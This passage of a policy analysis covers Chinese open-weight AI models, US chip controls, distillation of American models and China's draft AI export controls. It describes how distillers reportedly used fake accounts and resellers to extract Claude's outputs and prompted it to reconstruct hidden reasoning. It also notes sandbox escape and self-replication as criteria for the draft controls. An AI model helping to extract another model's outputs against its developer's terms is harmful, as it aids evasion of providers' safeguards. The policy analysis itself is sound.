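The House chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment that American phone companies bought from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later provided $1.9 billion to remove it, then another $3 billion as approved costs rose to nearly $5 billion. Sharma says the work still isn't finished after six years.

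A model is much easier to remove than equipment on thousands of towers. To replace one, a company tests some alternatives, rewrites its prompts and repeats any fine-tuning. It can reuse its training examples, which are often the most expensive part, but not the changes that fine-tuning made to the old model's weights. The chairmen say replacement can take months, which is plausible for a product like Cursor, whose quality depends on one carefully adapted model. A company that uses a model to sort customer messages should need far less time.

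Chinese models can be harder to find than Huawei equipment. An engineer can see a Huawei radio on a tower, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen therefore have a good argument for keeping records of which models a product contains, even if removing one is fairly cheap.

The comparison with phone networks also fails on control, because a network needs spare parts and software fixes from whoever made its equipment, while a downloaded model runs without its developer's help. Sharma agrees that the comparison fails for the weights, but thinks it holds for the cloud services, chips and training programmes that come with them. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system consisting of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement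 within a day under American pressure. Had the project gone ahead, Malaysia could have copied the model freely but would have needed Huawei for repairs and replacement chips.

Software could eventually tie Chinese models more closely to Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and by spring 2026 eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released. If future models run best on Chinese chips, users will have a reason to buy those chips. For now the tie is weak, because adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

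Technical standards could bind users too. Widespread adoption of Huawei's technology helped the company become a leading owner of patents essential to 5G networks. Luong warns that American developers could similarly lose their ability to set AI standards if Chinese models become the most widely used. So far, language models have no obvious equivalent of a 5G patent, and a company can replace one developer's model with another's without permission. Beijing's influence over standards is therefore mainly a future risk.

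Ethiopia's experience with ZTE shows how a buyer can regain some bargaining power. In 2006 it accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national phone network, which ZTE would supply. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had little bargaining power left, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Users of open models already have many suppliers to choose from. A second Chinese developer is useful if the first raises its prices, but not if Beijing restricts all Chinese developers at once.

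### If releases stopped tomorrow

Suppose every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow. The effect would depend on where each customer's model runs.

| Where the model runs | Developers stop publishing new weights | Developers also refuse foreign customers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Service continues | Access ends at once |
| An outside host | Current model keeps running; no successor | Usually the same, though large hosts could lose their licences |
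| The customer's own machines | Current model keeps running; no successor | Same |

If Chinese developers stopped releasing new versions of their models, most companies that host the models themselves wouldn't notice anything on the first day. The models would still answer questions as well as before, and engineers anywhere could maintain the software that runs them. Over the following months, the models would become outdated, lacking information about recent events and new programming tools. Companies would also no longer get new versions trained to resist newly discovered attacks.

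If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, other open models would eventually overtake the existing Chinese ones. The best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so at American developers' current pace, users of the Chinese model would go about three months without an improvement and then switch. From then on they would be roughly six months behind the frontier instead of three. A ban would cause a larger loss because it would also take away the Chinese models they already have.

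The estimate assumes that American companies keep releasing open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute thinks many developers choose Chinese models because American releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. American developers also learn from Chinese open models, so their progress might slow without them. The gap could then grow well beyond three months.

When Meta's Llama, then the most popular family of open models, fell behind, customers moved to DeepSeek and other Chinese developers without any help from Congress. Llama handled 37% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand studied on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none of its models was in the monthly top ten. About a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face still used Llama, although Meta had released little in the meantime, perhaps because some developers' tools or habits made them reluctant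 to switch. Customers could move easily because better open models were available, which might not be true if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs.

The loss would hurt some companies much more than others. DoorDash could give its lesser tasks to another cheap model, and Airbnb already chooses among many. A small company that competes with Cursor and has no Grok to fall back on would be in serious trouble within a few months, because its customers would compare its ageing model with the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. National projects would have more time, since a ministry can keep using an older model for longer than a coding company can.

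### What the export proposal changes

China's October 2026 proposal for new export controls on AI gave customers a reason to take the possibility of dependence seriously. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a column on the proposal, that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

This strengthens one part of the dependence argument, because it is evidence that the Chinese government may not always let companies publish their models. Users with only Chinese suppliers would be exposed to that decision no matter how many suppliers they had.

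But the proposal does not fit well with a long-term plan to make foreign users dependent before restricting supply. If dependence is still as shallow as Sharma thinks, a government hoping to exploit it should wait until switching is expensive. Beijing has instead raised the possibility early enough for customers to test alternatives and save copies of the models they use. It may have decided that some abilities are too dangerous to export, even if it loses customers as a result.

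A threat to withhold future models would work best against a company that needs the newest release and can't afford a closed model, and poorly against a bank that is happy with last year's model. The most exposed companies could reduce the risk fairly cheaply by keeping their training examples and tests in a form that works with any model, and by regularly using them with an American or European model.

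## Whether chip controls and limits on distillation can slow Chinese developers

A company can cope with losing Chinese models if it keeps a replacement ready, but it can't influence how strong the next ones will be. The US government is trying to do that by limiting the computing power Chinese developers can get and making it harder for them to train on the outputs of American models. Both measures target a handful of developers, so the government doesn't have to police millions of users.

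### The gap in computing power

In the leaked transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blames a shortage of computing power for nearly all of China's disadvantage in AI. Cheung and Wang take him to mean that China has 5% of American computing power, which puts it two years behind. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports instead that DeepSeek uses about one-twentieth (5%) of the computing power of the leading American companies and trails them by 12 to 18 months. Both accounts may describe the same remark, since the percentages match. If Zhang's version is right, the figure covers only DeepSeek, a startup with the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and leaves out other Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

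Other measures also show a large gap, though not always as large. The four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

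Developers use most of their research computing for experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only 12% of Z.ai's spending on research computing and 23% of MiniMax's. A company short of chips can therefore usually still train a good model, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand.

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The controls haven't left Chinese developers far behind. They may have kept those developers from catching up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

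### Rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could rent them abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

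The bureau issued a rule on November 19, 2026 to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad and data centres that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule can't have had much effect yet.

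A rough calculation shows what 750 chips can do. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. In a day, the chips would perform

750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so 750 chips could repeat that in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Thomas would require safety tests, would take the same chips more than ten years. The limit should therefore prevent a company from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, while leaving it plenty for fine-tuning.

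Small experiments are harder to restrict than large training runs. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company might therefore rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres. The chips would be useless for one very large training run but would work fairly well for hundreds of small tests, which account for most of a developer's research computing.

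The rule may also be challenged in court, because the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. Enforcement of the older controls has been uneven. A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which it isn't allowed to buy.

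Washington could also undo the controls by approving sales. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### Huawei's chips

Chip controls work only as long as China can't make enough good chips itself. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips were handling heavy user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei chip earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour, roughly 37% of what an unnamed rival's chip earned, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. On that measure, replacing one of the rival's chips takes about 2.7 Huawei chips, fewer than the four that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors it would take.

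Running a model is easier for these chips than training one. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch weights from memory for each token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the chip has half the memory speed of Nvidia's GB200 but only 17% of its peak arithmetic speed. Training relies mainly on arithmetic, so the training gap is probably nearer six to one. Chinese developers can still train on these chips if they accept the extra cost. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

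Huawei also can't make nearly enough chips, because the high-bandwidth memory they need is scarce in China. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

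DeepSeek's disclosure shows that China is becoming less dependent on Nvidia for serving customers. Chip controls can still limit training for at least the next two years, mainly because Huawei can't produce enough chips.

### How distillation works

Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, produces examples from which a weaker one, the student, learns. A company that wants its model to fix software bugs might proceed as follows:

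1. It collects or writes many thousands of programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It runs the resulting code and discards answers that don't work.
4. It fine-tunes the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same tasks.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or invent new tasks for it to practise on.

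Researchers originally used the word for a more thorough method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 60%, "grows" 30% and everything else 10%. In the original method, the student learns to match all of these numbers by minimising

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the probability the teacher assigns to token w and q(w) is the student's. A customer of a closed service normally sees only the token the teacher chose, such as "rises", so the student can only minimise −log q("rises"). It needs more examples to learn that "grows" was nearly as good.

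Closed developers usually hide their models' full reasoning as well, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek prompting Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer.

The dispute over distillation is about developers distilling another company's model against that company's terms. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and this is uncontroversial. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says Chinese developers got access through resellers that run thousands of fake accounts.

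### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on February 23, 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers and included some much larger numbers.

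| Company accused | When Anthropic published the figure | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 (for May to July) | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 (for May to July) | Over 151 million |

The Alibaba figure comes from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and the later Moonshot figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The Next Web also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. If so, those customers' data went to a second company without their knowledge.

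Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But it does give some specific evidence, saying that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary reseller's customers might also want the newest model, but they would be unlikely to switch so abruptly.

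The US government has backed the accusations. In a memo of April 23, 2026, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He acknowledged that the resulting models don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reported.

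China denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In September the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. Scholars at Fudan University see the accusations as the start of another round of technology controls.

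Some American companies are also wary of a crackdown. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July open letter asked policymakers not to confuse an ordinary training method with unauthorised data collection. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data. The cases aren't equivalent, because Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids this use of Claude.

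### Whether closed developers can stop it

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted. According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company had made it harder to probe Claude repeatedly through networks of resellers and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic said its system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of cases.

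That's a large reduction, but the campaigns had grown so much that even a tenth of their exchanges may be useful. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain over three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. The reduction also covers only reasoning, and a student model can learn from answers alone.

Anthropic says Chinese developers also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. It can't easily stop this by watching its own customers, since the conversations may have come from people with an honest purpose.

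Distillers can also move to whichever strong model has the weakest defences. American developers could help one another by sharing the warning signs of distillation, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they share little because they fear breaking antitrust law. It proposes that the government confirm such sharing is legal, which would be an easy improvement.

### How much of Chinese progress it explains

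Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to the February accusations. He writes that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter and probably came from a small team. He estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But using another model's answers to train a better model is a research problem, and some models' answers unexpectedly make the model trained on them worse.

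Lambert also points out that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a developer can't replace them with another model's answers.

Epoch AI thinks distillation matters somewhat more. In its newsletter, it guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by "several times" but does not close it. Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments training smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs.

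| Model | Weights used at each step | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but scored less than half as high as R1 in science. Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills much better than broad knowledge, so a distilled model can look closer to its teacher on a few popular tests than it is in general use.

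Lambert and Epoch AI both wrote before Anthropic reported the much larger Alibaba campaign, and the three American agencies may have evidence that neither had. If Alibaba's exchanges had the length Lambert assumed per exchange, they would contain at least 1.5 trillion tokens in total. But the agencies mention only "billions" of tokens, so the exchanges may have been much shorter. Just Security, which supports sanctions on the developers, wrote after the April memo that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. Outsiders still can't verify the agencies' description of distillation as "core".

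Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits, which The Decoder attributes to Anthropic's filters. If that is right, the results might be evidence that limits on distillation can slow Chinese developers. But K3 was also weak in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to filter, so Moonshot may have spent less effort on both.

Z.ai probably got most of GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits from its own training, which further weakens the explanation. An American developer found in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos. It accuses Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, but Z.ai would have met the same filters.

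I think it most likely that distillation saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and computing, especially in teaching models to program and use software tools, and that they would still build strong models without it. The time saved probably varies a lot between companies.

### Which limit would do more

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls look less effective than they are, because people credit Chinese ingenuity for abilities that came from American models. It adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well.

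The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. Training K3, which has 104 billion active weights, on 400 billion tokens of Claude's answers would therefore take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The 750 chips that a Chinese company may still rent without a licence could do that in about ten days. Chip controls do much more to limit reinforcement learning and experiments, for which Lambert thinks Chinese developers most need computing power.

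Lambert expects restricting chips to have far more effect than restricting distillation, because chips are physical goods and anyone with an account can save a model's answers. That seems right, although each measure makes the other more useful, because a developer with few chips gains more from distilling another model and would need more chips if it couldn't.

### What slowing would change

Chip controls and limits on distillation don't affect models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. People outside China can run these models on Nvidia chips that the controls don't restrict. The models are already good enough for attackers who look for default passwords.

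Slower progress would give defenders more time before the next dangerous ability becomes available to download. Suppose open models lag by six months in cyber ability and the controls cut Chinese developers' pace to 80% of the frontier's. After a year, the lag would grow to about eight and a half months, probably still too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment.

American open-weight models limit this benefit. The best of them is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Chinese developers were delayed by more than that, the strongest open model would be American, and criminals could download it just as easily. Slowing China would then do more to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers than to keep dangerous abilities from attackers.

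Released models can also pass on what their developers learned from American ones. CNAS (2026) warns that each time Chinese developers distil a new generation of American models, the whole Chinese industry makes lasting gains. Anyone who has K3's weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which Claude's customers can't do with Claude. This allows the original, more thorough kind of distillation. Even if Anthropic blocked all distillation of Claude, other developers could still learn from K3.

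## China's rules on release and its draft export controls

Chinese law did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, so other developers can learn from it. In July 2026 China had detailed rules for AI services offered to its public, but few that affected model files posted abroad. On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding large AI models to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

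### Rules for services inside China

The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, dates from 2023. It requires a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China to keep forbidden content out of the chatbot's answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exempt developers that don't offer their models to the public in China, so a laboratory that only uploads weights to a foreign website doesn't need approval under the measures.

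Webster considers the Chinese rules "unusually well developed" for AI services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring. The rules affect foreign users of open-weight models only indirectly, through the censorship that developers train into the weights.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee addresses wider dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance rather than law, and a developer can follow it and still publish its weights. The first version, from September 2024, mentioned that AI might one day seek power and escape human control. Version 2.0, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that flaws in open models can pass to products built on them, and that criminals can misuse such models. The committee issued version 3.0 in September 2026.

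Export law gave the government a more direct way to intervene. Since 2001 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). Officials revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. In 2020 they added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

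### From a court roundtable to the Ministry of Commerce

Chinese legal scholars had argued for several years that the government should treat open models according to how sensitive they are. One, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the group that drafted a model law on AI for legislators to consider. Another, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that developers could not publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find security flaws.

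In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme to a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang describe all these proposals and call the approach tiered governance. The October draft resembles Chen's scheme, but its middle tier differs in an important way.

| Technology | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | MOFCOM's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | File a record with regulators | No export licence |
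| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Export licence, automatic for open release |
| Core to national security | Normally no open release | Export prohibited |

Chen wanted officials to assess a frontier model before anyone published it. MOFCOM proposes an automatic licence, which sounds more like a notification.

Officials began work on the revision in the first half of 2026, according to a state-media account that UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* summarises. They may have been drafting it when the roundtable met, so the similarity doesn't show that the ministry took the idea from Chen. Kimi K3 can't have prompted the work because it came out in July, though it may have influenced the final text.

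Reuters reported in early July that MOFCOM had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and two of its sources said the meetings covered limits on both closed and open models. The sources didn't know whether or when any restrictions would take effect. Limits could mean removing some abilities before release or keeping the strongest version closed, Webster pointed out in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in his newsletter, Transpacifica. Officials at the meetings also raised treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences, Cheung and Wang report, so they were worried about losing know-how as well as what foreigners might do with the models.

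In July, Xi Jinping praised openness and called for control in the same speech. By the end of that month, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining tiered governance to a general audience. Announcement 48, proposed in October, is meant to provide for both openness and control.

### What the draft covers

MOFCOM wants to add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

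The prohibited entries include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents for military or core government systems. They also include technology for writing malicious code that can attack such systems and evade their defences. Colville adds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the criteria for this last entry include success at escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. Both abilities are relevant to loss of control as well as to ordinary hacking.

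The restricted entries cover the core technology of a large model, which means its weights, unpublished checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for training it or running it faster. A developer needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, or weights.
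- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for general performance, a specialised skill, global use, safety or training efficiency.

The last condition could cover many models. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that MOFCOM doesn't name a ranking body and that existing rankings often disagree. Since safety is one of the measures, an otherwise mediocre model could in principle need a licence because it was unusually safe.

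A separate restriction applies to models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Reports differ on whether this restriction applies on its own or only in combination with the other conditions. In Bloomberg's account, published by The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence only if its developer had also trained it on important data. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from the international law firm Akin, lists the conditions as alternatives, as do ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) likewise reports the state-media explanation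 that models trained on important data need a licence "whatever their size".

The law firms are almost certainly right, because they follow the draft entry by entry. On their reading, either size or important data alone is enough to bring a model under the controls. Bloomberg's version would cover far fewer models, and outsiders usually couldn't tell which ones, because Chinese developers rarely publish their training data.

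A model is exempt from the restriction on important data if that data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, does not substantially improve research into core technologies in its field, and does not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also take suitable security measures. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 30 billion tokens, enough for a large collection of hospital or geological records. Data that is already lawfully public doesn't count as important data for this purpose.

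The draft's AI entries contain almost nothing on biology. The draft would prohibit the export of some techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but Akin's list has no entry for a language model that could explain them. Huang's proposal would have covered such a model. Under the draft, a model that was very good at helping with biological weapons would need a licence only if it met one of the general conditions, such as size.

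### Two models under the thresholds

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it passes the second threshold easily. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts only three other Chinese models above two trillion, one from Baidu and two from Alibaba.

K3 probably falls well short on computing. At the usual six operations per active weight for each token, and with 104 billion active weights, Moonshot would have needed to train it on

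10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 160 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. MOFCOM chose the same figure that President Biden used in a 2023 executive order and that California uses in its AI safety law. For now it affects American laboratories much more than Chinese ones. The number of weights is a better measure of the strongest Chinese models, because their mixture-of-experts designs need relatively little computing for their size.

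K3 therefore counts as a restricted technology, but its published weights don't need a licence, because the draft exempts AI technology that is already public. The exemption covers only what Moonshot published, so the company would need a licence to give a foreign partner its private training code or an unreleased checkpoint.

Now take a model with one trillion weights, 40 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens. It has half the weights that would require a licence, and its training took

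6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 7% of the computing threshold. If it used no important data and has no listed ability, such as advanced vulnerability discovery, everything depends on the rankings. Heavy use could be enough. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which is cheap and below two trillion weights, ranked first for use on OpenRouter in October, and Chinese state media treat that ranking as a sign of success abroad.

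The ranking has to apply at the time of export, which makes this condition hard to use on new models. A model that nobody outside the company has tried has no usage figures or independent test scores, so it can hardly be in anyone's top ten if the developer publishes the weights on the first day. If the developer offers hosted access first, as Moonshot did for 11 days with K3, the model may climb the rankings and need a licence by the time the weights are ready. A developer could avoid this by publishing sooner, but that would leave less time for outside testing, an outcome MOFCOM presumably doesn't want.

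Developers can also avoid the size limit, for instance by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. But Alibaba announced in September that it plans models with five to ten trillion, and ChinaTalk expects several other laboratories to exceed two trillion with their next releases. The threshold will soon cover most leading Chinese models unless officials raise it. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

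### Whether publishing weights is an export

The exemption for public technology may not cover a model's first release. Weights aren't public until somebody uploads them, so the upload might need a licence even though later downloads don't.

MOFCOM's explanation suggests that releasing AI technology as open source counts as an export. In its question-and-answer statement, which IThome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full, the ministry lists such releases among the "technology exports" that would qualify for automatic licences. It describes the procedure as 即报即出, which roughly means that a company reports the export and then goes ahead.

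Companies already have to register exports of any listed technology, even though the list is still only a proposal. This requirement took effect on October 16 and includes exports that were already under way. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations. MiniMax told Reuters that its registration covered the open-source release of "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒*. If MiniMax could register models it hadn't yet released, officials probably weren't testing each finished model for danger.

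The registration rule is less clear. It requires companies to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or put it under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The listed cases don't explicitly include putting a file on a public website, but an open licence lets people anywhere use the weights, which fits the licensing case fairly well. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Akin considered the scope of the requirement unsettled as of November 20.

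A developer might try to get around the rule by publishing its weights on a Chinese website first, then claiming the exemption for public weights when it uploads them to Hugging Face. Officials probably wouldn't accept this, because it would make the licence for open release pointless. But they would need to say that a public upload in China is already an export because foreigners can download it.

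Whether a first upload counts as an export matters most for prohibited technology, because automatic licences are available only for restricted entries. If it counts, nobody may publish a model in a prohibited category. If it doesn't, a developer could release the model and then claim the exemption because the model was now public, which would make the prohibition useless. A government that wanted to keep dangerous hacking tools in the country would be unlikely to accept that.

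Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the announcement and while the registration requirement was in force. K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the world, so it very probably ranked in the top ten on some measure, and Moonshot should have registered it. The new system, at least in its temporary form, didn't prevent the model's release.

### Easier to publish than to sell

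Under the draft, a company's obligations depend on how foreigners get access to a restricted model.

| How foreigners get access | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer's online service or app | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on a phone or other device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| A first open release | Automatic licence |
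| The developer's own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Private delivery of unpublished weights to a customer | Ordinary licence |

The draft export controls distinguish between using a model and possessing it. A customer who sends questions to a server in China gets answers but no weights, so the technology hasn't left the country. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same distinction in the biomedicine entries, where officials separate a reusable research platform from the individual drugs companies develop with it.

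These rules treat a private sale of weights more strictly than an open release, even though the private sale is less risky because the developer knows who the customer is. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse, to give one German bank the weights of a new three-trillion-parameter model under a confidential contract, but it would qualify for an automatic licence if it released the same weights to everyone. MOFCOM may have accepted the inconsistency because it wants to protect open release and has no other way to do so within a system designed for contracts between companies.

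The exemption for hosted access could also encourage developers to keep models closed, because a company that sells access through its own servers in China can avoid the licensing system. The effect should be small while officials grant automatic licences promptly, but would grow if they began to delay them.

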